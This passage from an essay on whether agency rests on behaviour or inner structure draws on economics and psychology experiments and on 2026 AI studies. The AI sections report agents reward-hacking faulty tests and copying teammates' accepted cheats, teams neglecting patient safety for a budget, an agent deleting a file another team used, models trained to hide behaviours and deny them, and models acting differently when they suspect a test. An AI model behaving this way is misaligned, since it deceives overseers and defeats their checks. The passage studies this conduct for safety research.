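| Random, without a limit | about 78%, and 49% in the worst market |

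Replacing the students with random programs made almost no difference as long as the budget limit remained. Removing the limit made a large difference, even though it didn't make the programs any more or less clever.

For example, suppose a market has two buyers with values of 100 and 70, and two sellers with costs of 40 and 120. The best outcome is a single trade between the buyer at 100 and the seller at 40, for a gain of 60. Without a budget limit, all four may trade, which reduces the total gain to 170 − 160 = 10. With the limit, nobody can trade with the seller at 120. The buyer at 70 might still reach the seller at 40 first, for a gain of only 30. But if the buyers choose bids at random between 0 and their values, the buyer at 100 will bid higher 65 per cent of the time. Against a buyer with a value of 20, it would bid higher 90 per cent of the time, so the mistakes that would lose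 the most gain are also the least likely.

Later work found limits to the result. Dave Cliff and Janet Bruten showed in 1997 that the average price in a market of random traders comes close to the theoretical equilibrium only if supply and demand are roughly symmetrical. In an ordinary double auction, the traders with the most to gain also tend to trade early and leave, which narrows the range of possible prices for the rest. In 2002 Paul Brewer, Charles Plott and colleagues prevented this by continually renewing supply and demand. Prices still converged on the equilibrium in markets of people, but not in markets of random programs. Convergence in Gode and Sunder's market therefore depended partly on market conditions that people can do without.

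Steven Gjerstad and Jason Shachat raised a different objection in 2007. Gode and Sunder treat the budget limit as a market rule, but refusing to trade at a loss is also a basic form of rationality. If the limit belongs to the trader, the experiment shows that a little rationality is enough for efficiency, not that none is needed. As with Simon's treatment of memory, how much the situation explains depends on where we draw the line between it and the agent.

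### Personality and situations

Psychologists have argued about the same test for decades. In *Personality and Assessment* (1968), Walter Mischel reviewed studies of whether people who show a trait such as honesty or punctuality in one situation also show it in others. The correlations rarely exceeded about 0.3, so behaviour in one situation usually accounted for less than a tenth of the variation in another. Much of the evidence was old, including work from the 1920s in which Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May gave thousands of schoolchildren chances to cheat, lie and steal. They found that a child who cheated on one kind of test often didn't cheat on another.

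Seymour Epstein replied in 1979 that a single act is a poor measure of anyone, just as a single question is a poor exam. He had students keep daily records of their feelings and behaviour for several weeks. One day predicted another badly, but averages over many days were very stable. A standard formula shows why. If the correlation between any two occasions is *r*, the correlation between two averages, each over *n* occasions, is

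*nr* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*).

With *r* = 0.25 and *n* = 12, this gives 3/3.75 = 0.8. Luck and mood largely cancel out, leaving whatever is constant about the person.

Both findings can be true, because someone who knows a student's average can predict next month's average well and still have little idea what the student will do this afternoon. Mischel and Philip Peake also pointed out in 1982 that averaging over repeated occasions of one kind shows that a person is stable over time, not that they behave consistently across different kinds of situation. In their study of conscientiousness among college students, consistency across situations stayed low even after averaging.

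Mischel and Yuichi Shoda later found a different kind of stability. They and their colleagues observed children at a summer camp for more than 150 hours each, and recorded how each child reacted when, for example, another child teased them or an adult warned them. Many of the children had stable profiles of the form "if this happens, then the child does that". An invented example, measured in verbal outbursts per hundred occasions, shows how much an average can hide.

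| | Teased by a child | Warned by an adult | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milo | 40 | 10 | 25 |
| Nadia | 10 | 40 | 25 |
| Average | 25 | 25 | 25 |

On average, the two children are equally aggressive and the two situations provoke equal aggression. Someone who knew only these averages would always predict 25 and be wrong by 15 each time. An accurate prediction requires knowing both the child and the situation.

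These profiles give some support to both sides. Milo's outbursts depend on the situation, as Mischel had stressed in 1968, but the pattern is a stable fact about Milo. An externalist can point out that a profile is a set of dispositions that observers recorded without looking inside anyone. But Mischel and Shoda explained the profiles by an inner system of expectations, goals and ways of interpreting events. They also found it more useful to describe situations by their meaning to a child, such as being teased, than by their location. An internalist can take this as a sign that the child's interpretation explains the behaviour. The externalist can answer that observers found out which features of a situation mattered by seeing which ones the child's behaviour varied with.

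### The same AI model in different company

Experiments on AI models can hold the agent fixed much more strictly than experiments on people, because researchers can run exact copies of one model in as many situations as they like. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave AI agents programming problems in which one of the tests was faulty, so correct code would fail it. The agents were instructed not to get round the tests, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent cheated if, for instance, it wrote code that recognised the faulty test and returned the wrong answer needed to pass it.

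When agents running OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna model worked alone, 7 per cent cheated. In teams with a shared record of everyone's submissions, 94 per cent cheated once the record contained a teammate's cheat marked "accepted", compared with 4 per cent when it contained only honest work. Vaid then planted identical cheats in the record and changed only the accompanying information. Adding one line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced cheating from 96 to 68 per cent.

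Social influence doesn't explain all of this, because a third of the agents in teams cheated in the first round, before they could see any teammate's work. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the team's instructions saying that code that passed the visible tests would be accepted. When agents working alone read the same sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, while only 4 of 68 agents in teams cheated without it.

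Cheating also spread through networks of 256 agents in which each agent could see the work of six neighbours. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest. But on a second programming problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so the task, which is also part of the situation, mattered more in this case than the neighbours did.

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine copies of the same model, one managing and eight writing code. In one task they had to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. The program could treat at most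 14 of the 100 patients within the budget, but 28 had sepsis, so it could not meet both goals.

Teams gave more weight to the budget than single agents did. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the sepsis detection rate was 59 percentage points lower for programs built by teams than for those built by single agents. With Sonnet 4.6, the difference was about 1 point. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest difference of the five models, at 3 points. So the effect of working in a team depended on both the model and the task.

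Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, a term from research on why people are less likely to help in an emergency when others are present. Agents in teams kept to their own part of the program, so they were less likely than single agents to test the whole program or fix problems they noticed. On the sepsis task, these differences accounted for 84 per cent of the gap between teams and single agents. An experimental change supports this statistical estimate. When the manager gave one agent responsibility for the safety of the whole system, the share of cases the team's program caught rose by an average of 26 percentage points. On the news task, the link between these behaviours and safety was weaker.

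Both studies explain large changes in behaviour without looking inside the model. An accepted cheat might spread because agents take it as permission or because it shows them how to cheat. Vaid also looked inside a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B, and measured whether it registered permission. The measure was higher for a cheat marked "accepted" (0.49) than for the same cheat without a label (0.35), but the margins of error overlap, so this result is less clear than those of the experiments.

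### Different AI models in the same situation

The other half of the test gives a very different impression. In December 2026 the AI security company Gray Swan published results for 20 models tested on the same 25 scenarios. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one scenario in which an agent had to free up space in a shared file store and deleted a large file that another team was still using.

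| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Small differences between models mean little here, since Claude Opus 5.5's rate of 4.1 per cent has an error range of 1.2 to 7.8 per cent. The difference between 0.8 and 62.8 per cent is far too large to be due to chance, and it must come from the models because the scenarios were the same.

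Comparing this gap with the one Vaid found can't show whether models or situations matter more, because the result depends on which models and situations the researchers happened to choose. Milder situations would have reduced Vaid's effect, and more similar models would have reduced Gray Swan's.

In one experiment, Vaid varied both at once by giving three OpenAI models records that differed in the number of accepted cheats. The figures are the percentages of agents that cheated.

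| | No accepted cheat | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44 | 96 | 100 |
| gpt-4.1 | 9 | 86 | 94 |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17 | 58 | 68 |

Each row of the table shows one model, and each column shows one situation. Of the three models, gpt-4.1 was the most honest when no accepted cheat was in view, but gpt-5.6-terra was the most honest after one accepted cheat. Like Milo and Nadia, the models have different profiles, so a single rate of cheating can't describe them. Claude Opus 5.5, which Vaid also tested, never copied an accepted cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Vaid warns that such rankings may not hold elsewhere, since another study found that an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did. Gray Swan's rankings also change between tests. Faisal notes that Google's newest models were among the best at resisting hidden instructions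 in the material they read, but cheated more than the leading models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

### Causes of behaviour and the nature of agency

Vaid concludes that cheating is not just a property of a single model, because identical models behaved differently alone and with others. That conclusion is right about how often a model cheats. But a model that would cheat after seeing a cheat accepted has that disposition even while it works alone and honestly. The shared record triggers the disposition, which still belongs to the model rather than the group.

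Groups can have features that their members lack. Miehling and colleagues argue that fairly simple agents can, by interacting, form a system that reasons about causes better than any of them, and that this system has a kind of collective agency. Gode and Sunder's market shows that a good collective result isn't enough for collective agency. Its random traders achieved nearly all the possible gains, but nothing in the market represented how bids lead to gains, and Miehling and colleagues require an agent to have that kind of representation.

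Explaining behaviour by its situation also doesn't show whether an agent produced it. A marble rolling down Simon's beach would leave a crooked track, and the pebbles and dunes would explain its turns as well as they explain the ant's. Business students and random programs reached the same efficiency for much the same reason, but nobody concludes that the students weren't agents.

Differences between agents in the same situation don't establish internalism, though they may look like better evidence for it. Something inside the models must explain why one cheats in 0.8 per cent of runs and another in 62.8 per cent. But the models also have different policies, and an externalist can say that only this difference matters to what kind of agents they are. Deciding between the two views would require systems with the same policy and different internal structures, such as Aunt Bertha and Block's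 robot, and neither half of the test could distinguish them.

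## What accounts limited to behaviour fail to explain

Gray Swan's figures show that some AI models cheat far more often than others in the same scenarios, but they don't explain why. Sometimes an outside description leaves things unexplained only because nobody has observed enough. Someone who has watched a robot only in dry weather can't be sure how it will handle snow, but could find out by watching it through a winter. Such gaps count against external grounding only if they would remain for an observer who knew the agent's whole policy. But real observers never do, and several well-known results suggest that they explain and predict more when they also have a hypothesis about the agent's internal structure.

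### Rats that learned without food

Macmillan's *Latent Learning* describes a 1930 experiment in which the psychologists Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik ran three groups of rats through a maze once a day and counted their wrong turns.

| Group | Food at the end of the maze | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | every day | fell steadily |
| 2 | never | remained high |
| 3 | from day 11 | high at first, then a sharp drop on day 12 |

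Macmillan's *Latent learning of a maze* reports that on day 12 the rats in group 3, which had found food once, did as well as those in group 1, which had found it eleven times. This is hard to explain if rats learn a route only through reward, because group 3 should then have done only about as well as group 1 did on day 2, when those rats had also found food once. Tolman concluded that the rats had formed a "cognitive map" of the maze while wandering about unfed, and used it when they had a reason to.

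Some behaviourists replied that exploring satisfies a drive of its own, so the rats had been rewarded all along. Behaviourists also pointed to an earlier experiment of the same kind, in which errors fell slightly before any food appeared. In *A Review of B. F. Skinner's Verbal Behavior*, the linguist Chomsky (1959) objected that if the only evidence for such a drive is that the animals learned, the claim that learning needs reward is empty. He cited monkeys that kept performing well on a discrimination task when their only reward was thirty seconds of looking out of a window. As with food, a behaviourist could avoid the charge of emptiness by testing whether the window also works as a reward on another task.

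A simpler reply is to add a second external variable. Let *h*(*m*, *r*) be the number of errors a rat makes after *m* earlier runs and *r* rewards. Then the experiment found that

*h*(11, 1) ≈ *h*(11, 11), and both are well below *h*(1, 1).

*h* summarises the result without mentioning a map, but it doesn't predict what the rats would do if someone blocked a passage or moved the food. Hypotheses about what the rats learned do predict this. A rat that knew the layout could take another route, whereas a rat that had merely learned to avoid certain dead ends might be lost. Both hypotheses explain the drop on day 12, so the drop alone doesn't show that rats have maps.

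*Behaviorism, latent learning, and cognitive maps*, a review of 48 introductory psychology textbooks, criticises them for stating that latent learning experiments showed unequivocally that learning needs no reinforcement. *Re-Charting Tolman's Cognitive Maps* (Delmore, 2025) disputes the usual view that Tolman gave up behaviourism when he wrote about cognitive maps in 1948.

The experiment only slightly weakens the case for external grounding. Before the rats in group 3 reached the food on day 11, they looked as if they had learned almost nothing. But they differed from untrained rats in what they would do once they had found food, which is a difference in dispositions. The result counts against equating learning with a change in present performance.

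### Timing a process in the mind

An observer can sometimes learn a good deal about an inner process from behaviour alone. In *Mental Rotation of Three-Dimensional Objects*, Shepard and Metzler (1971) showed each of eight adults 1,600 pairs of line drawings. Every drawing showed ten cubes joined into an arm with three right-angled bends. Half the pairs showed the same object in different orientations, and the other half showed mirror-image objects that no rotation could make match. Participants pulled one lever for "same" and another for "different", and they were right about 97 per cent of the time.

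When two matching objects had the same orientation, people took about a second to respond. When the orientations differed by 180 degrees, they took between four and six seconds, depending on the person. In between, the time rose in a straight line with the angle. Shepard and Metzler put the average rate at roughly 60 degrees a second. For someone who works at that rate and needs one second for everything else, the response time in seconds for an angle of *θ* degrees is

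*t* = 1 + *θ*/60,

which is two seconds for 60 degrees and four for 180. All eight people said afterwards that they had imagined one object turning until it lined up with the other.

Half of the matching pairs differed by a turn in the plane of the page, so one drawing was the other tilted. The rest differed by a turn in depth, which changes the drawing itself. If people were comparing flat drawings, they should have found turns in depth harder, but they responded just as fast to both kinds. This suggests they were working with something like a three-dimensional object.

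A list of the levers people pulled would not have shown which method they used, because every method that gives the right answers produces the same list. The time people took distinguished the methods, as running time would distinguish two methods of sorting numbers.

But the times fit other explanations as well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Rotation* reports that Marcel Just and Patricia Carpenter tracked people's eyes during a version of the task. They argued that larger angles take longer because people have to glance back and forth more often. However, Lynn Cooper and Shepard had found a similar effect with only one picture in view, when they asked people whether a tilted letter was normal or reversed. Responses took longer the further the letter was from upright, though the relation was less linear. This counts against the eye-movement explanation, but not against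 the explanation that people deal with an object's parts one at a time instead of rotating a whole image.

There may be a limit to how far this kind of evidence can go. Anderson (1978), in *The Status of Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery*, considered whether mental images are stored like pictures or as abstract statements. He argued that one can't test a claim about the format without also specifying the processes that work on it, because a different process can make up for a different format. For example, suppose that one theory stores a picture *r* and turns it slightly by a process *P*. A second theory stores a list of statements *f*(*r*), from which one could reconstruct the picture exactly. Let its process be

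*P*′ = *f* ∘ *P* ∘ *f*⁻¹, so that *P*′(*f*(*r*)) = *f*(*P*(*r*)).

After any number of turns, the statements exactly describe the picture in the first theory at that point. If each turn also takes the same time in both theories, they predict the same answers and response times. Anderson thought simplicity and efficiency might help decide some questions, such as whether people use one code for words and images or two. But he concluded that only decisive physiological data could show whether an image is like a picture or like a set of statements.

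Hayes-Roth (1978), in *Distinguishing theories of representation*, replied that Anderson's theorem does not support this conclusion. One fallacy he listed was the assumption that a reversible translation connects the states of rival theories. The criticism is fair because real formats may lose information. A statement that an arm bends to the left does not record how sharply it bends, so a mind that stored only such statements would make mistakes that a mind with pictures would not. Anderson's conclusion is therefore safest for theories designed to imitate each other.

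When two theories do agree on everything a person would do, including how long it would take, observing more behaviour can't show which is correct. An externalist can say that the format of people's mental images makes no difference to whether those people are agents or what they are trying to do, and that seems right. But psychologists also want to know how people solve the task, and in this case an account limited to behaviour can't explain that.

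### Chomsky and Skinner on language

In 1957 Skinner published *Verbal Behavior*, which tried to explain speech with the concepts he had used for rats and pigeons. Chomsky accepted working from behaviour in his review of the book, which is often said to have refuted behaviourism. He wrote that without independent evidence from neurophysiology, researchers can only infer an organism's structure from a record of inputs and responses. But he objected to Skinner's confidence that the function linking inputs to responses is simple and that the speaker contributes very little to it.

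In Skinner's laboratory, a stimulus might be a light that signals to a rat when pressing a bar will produce food. An experimenter can switch the light on and off and measure what follows. Skinner extended the term "stimulus" to cases such as a person looking at a painting and saying "Dutch", and said that subtle properties of the painting control the response. Chomsky pointed out that the person could also have said "Clashes with the wallpaper", "Hanging too low" or "Remember our camping trip last summer?" Skinner would then have to name a different property each time. We can identify that property only after hearing the remark, so we can't use it to predict what the person will say.

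Chomsky argued that "reinforcement" has the same problem. A food pellet is a definite event that follows a definite act, but Skinner also counted an artist as reinforced by a work's effects on other people, and a writer as reinforced by readers centuries later. Some of his reinforcers are only imagined. When the term is used this broadly, Chomsky said, "X is reinforced by Y" just means that X wants or likes Y. He also objected to Skinner's account of threats. Skinner said that people learn to respond to a threat when doing so has ended such threats before, and when injury has followed them. Taken literally, Chomsky wrote, this means that no one will respond properly to "Your money or your life" without a past history of being killed.

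His other argument concerned new sentences. Newspaper readers constantly meet sentences unlike any they have come across before, understand them at once and notice misprints. A behaviourist may say that they generalise from familiar sentences to similar ones, but then has to explain what makes two sentences similar. Shared words and a shared pattern of word types are not enough. Chomsky's examples include these:

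- "Friendly young dogs seem harmless" is an English sentence, but "furiously sleep ideas green colorless" is not, although both have the same grammatical frame on the account Skinner accepted.
- "Struggling artists can be a nuisance" and "Marking papers can be a nuisance" also look alike. But if we replace "can be", the first needs "are" and the second needs "is".

Chomsky proposed that speakers have internalised a grammar, a system of rules that generates the sentences of their language much as axioms generate theorems. Some of the rules are optional. A speaker chooses among them to say something, and a listener has to work out those choices to understand it. Chomsky admitted that a grammar describes what a speaker can do and does not by itself explain what the speaker will say next.

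When his review of Skinner's *Verbal Behavior* was reprinted in 1967, Chomsky wrote that he knew of no attempt to answer it. The psychologist Kenneth MacCorquodale answered it in 1970 in *On Chomsky's Review of Skinner's Verbal Behavior*. He said that Skinner's book offers the hypothesis that the laws already found in the laboratory also cover speech, and that a hypothesis needn't come with experiments that confirm it. He also said that many variables affect a remark at once, so one shouldn't expect a painting alone to determine what a viewer says about it. He complained that Chomsky had attacked ideas that weren't Skinner's, such as the theory that a reward works by reducing a drive.

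MacCorquodale rightly points out that many variables can together determine what someone says. If a museum guide has just asked where the painter came from, "Dutch" is easy to predict, and the guide's question is as observable as a flashing light. But for a remark that nobody has prompted, the behaviourist still has to name the variables before hearing it. MacCorquodale's complaint that Chomsky criticises a theory of drives Skinner didn't hold is partly unfair, since Chomsky mentions that Skinner rejected it. MacCorquodale also concedes a lot by calling Skinner's *Verbal Behavior* a hypothesis, because Skinner wrote as though the basic processes were already fairly well understood. The reply is weakest on new sentences, because the laws found in the laboratory don't specify which sentences count as similar.

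Reinforcement may still have a role in learning to speak. Chomsky himself listed it as an important factor, along with imitation and curiosity. *How Much of Language Acquisition Does Operant Conditioning Explain?* accepts that Skinner overstated his case but notes that textbooks often present the debate as if Chomsky simply won.

An externalist can accept the criticisms in Chomsky's review of Skinner. A person's dispositions include which strings of words she would accept and which she would find ambiguous, and a grammar can serve as a compact description of these dispositions. Chomsky makes the further claim that the grammar is inside her. But his evidence is still behaviour, such as the choice between "are" and "is", and two different sets of rules might fit all her judgements equally well. The review is a strong argument that "stimulus" and "reinforcement" are too crude for describing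 speech, but a weaker one against grounding agency in behaviour.

### Predicting behaviour in new situations

Knowing what is inside a system matters more in practice when its surroundings change. Suppose a robot carries parcels around a warehouse where everyone must wear a high-visibility vest. For a year it has stopped whenever someone stepped in front of it. Its policy may be to stop for people or to stop for vests.

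| In the robot's path | Stops for people | Stops for vests |
|---|---|---|
| Person in a vest | stops | stops |
| Empty floor | keeps going | keeps going |
| Vest hanging on a trolley | keeps going | stops |
| Visitor without a vest | stops | keeps going |

The year's record covers only the first two rows. Call the policies *A* and *B*. Both give every event in the record a probability of 1, so by Bayes' rule

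*P*(*A* | record) / *P*(*B* | record) = *P*(*A*) / *P*(*B*) × 1/1.

However long the record grows, it leaves the odds where they started, and the difference could cost a visitor's life.

This is a shortage of data, because the managers could push a dummy without a vest in front of the robot. But first they have to think of it. If a scene can vary in 20 ways, each either present or absent, there are 2²⁰ combinations, or just over a million. Engineers who traced the signal to the brakes might find that it depends on only two of the 20 features. They would then have four combinations to test. Even an imperfect look inside would help. Suppose an inspection method reports "vest" for nine in ten robots that stop for vests and for one in ten that stop for people. If the two policies were equally likely beforehand, a report of "vest" raises the probability of *B* to

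0.9 × 0.5 / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5) = 0.9.

Facts about how the robot learned would help too. If every person in its training pictures wore a vest, the managers should worry even before they open up the robot.

The same problem arises with Bellot and colleagues' two medical models. A world model recovered by Richens and colleagues' method is little help where the agent was never competent.

### Searching AI models for hidden behaviour

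With AI models, researchers can measure how much it helps to look inside. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 language models, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, opposing AI regulation or secretly favouring a particular country, and to not admit to it when asked. A separate AI system then investigated each model through ordinary chat, sometimes with one extra tool, and finished with ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. An investigation succeeded if any guess was right. The researchers repeated the investigation 16 times for each model and tool.

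| Tool added to ordinary chat | Successful investigations |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Having the model continue raw text, outside any conversation | 58.0% |
| Having the model write the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Supplying the start of the model's answer | 51.6% |
| Altering the model's internal activity to make it more honest | 22.3% |

The three most successful tools use only what the model writes, though under conditions that ordinary users rarely create. Marks and colleagues introduced one of them, which makes the model write the user's part, in 2025. The tools did well only when another AI system wrote a wide variety of prompts for them, and otherwise did no better than chat alone.

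Tools that read or altered the models' internal activity gave mixed results. They raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on one group of models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had weaker training against confessing. They made almost no difference on models that had learned from example conversations. On the models with the strongest training against confessing, tools that had helped elsewhere often made results worse.

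These results depend on the tools available in early 2026 and on an investigator that often used them badly, so they give an externalist only limited support. Sheshadri and colleagues found that some tools produced useful evidence, but the investigator ignored it, lost it among irrelevant results or failed to turn it into a correct guess. A better investigator might learn more from the same internal evidence.

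The results also show that what an investigator finds depends heavily on the situations it tries. With chat alone, the investigator discovered in 17 of 64 attempts that the model deferred to users even when they were wrong. This rose to 41 when the investigator could also read summaries of conversations that another program had staged with the model. For a hidden behaviour about animal welfare, the same summaries reduced its successes from 60 to 37. The staged conversations were mostly about opportunities for serious sabotage, so they brought out some behaviours and distracted from others.

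### When a model suspects a test

The warehouse managers can test their robot with a dummy because the robot does not recognise the test. Some AI models released in 2026 voice suspicions that they are being tested, and Anthropic says this makes their real-world behaviour harder to predict. Suppose one model always follows its instructions, while another follows them only when it suspects a test. If both recognise every test, their test results will be identical.

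More tests help only if some of them are convincing. If a model takes one test in a hundred for real use, and each test is independent of the others, the chance that at least one of 100 tests shows its ordinary behaviour is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63.

Even then, a model that misbehaves only occasionally might do nothing wrong in that one test. Researchers could also watch the model in real use, but by then any harm may have been done. Its disposition is still a fact about its behaviour, so the behavioural account does not fail in principle. But testers can't get enough data just by running more tests, and evidence from inside the model would be especially valuable here.

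In October 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviewed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning harm from models acting on aims their developers didn't intend. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. A prediction based on what a model can't do gives little reassurance about a more capable successor.

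### How researchers check findings about the inside

Externalists can reply that researchers have to check what they find inside a system against what the system does. Sheshadri and colleagues could score the tools that read internal activity only because they already knew which behaviour each model had. They had confirmed this by rating each model's responses to 50 scenarios designed to bring the behaviour out. A neuroscientist who says that a pattern of electrical activity in the brain represents a rotated object likewise has to connect the pattern with what the person sees, says or does.

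An internalist can answer that internal evidence can be grounds for rejecting a judgement based on behaviour, even if behaviour first gave that evidence its meaning. In Putnam's example, people first identified polio by its symptoms, but later relied on the virus when the two conflicted. Similarly, if an inspection method had proved reliable on thousands of models, its results might justify distrusting a model that had behaved perfectly in every test.

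But the distrust would be about what that model would do. If the method detected a hidden aim that the model would not act on in any circumstances, engineers would have good reason to conclude that the result was wrong. The comparison with polio fails here, because a patient can carry the virus without ever showing symptoms.
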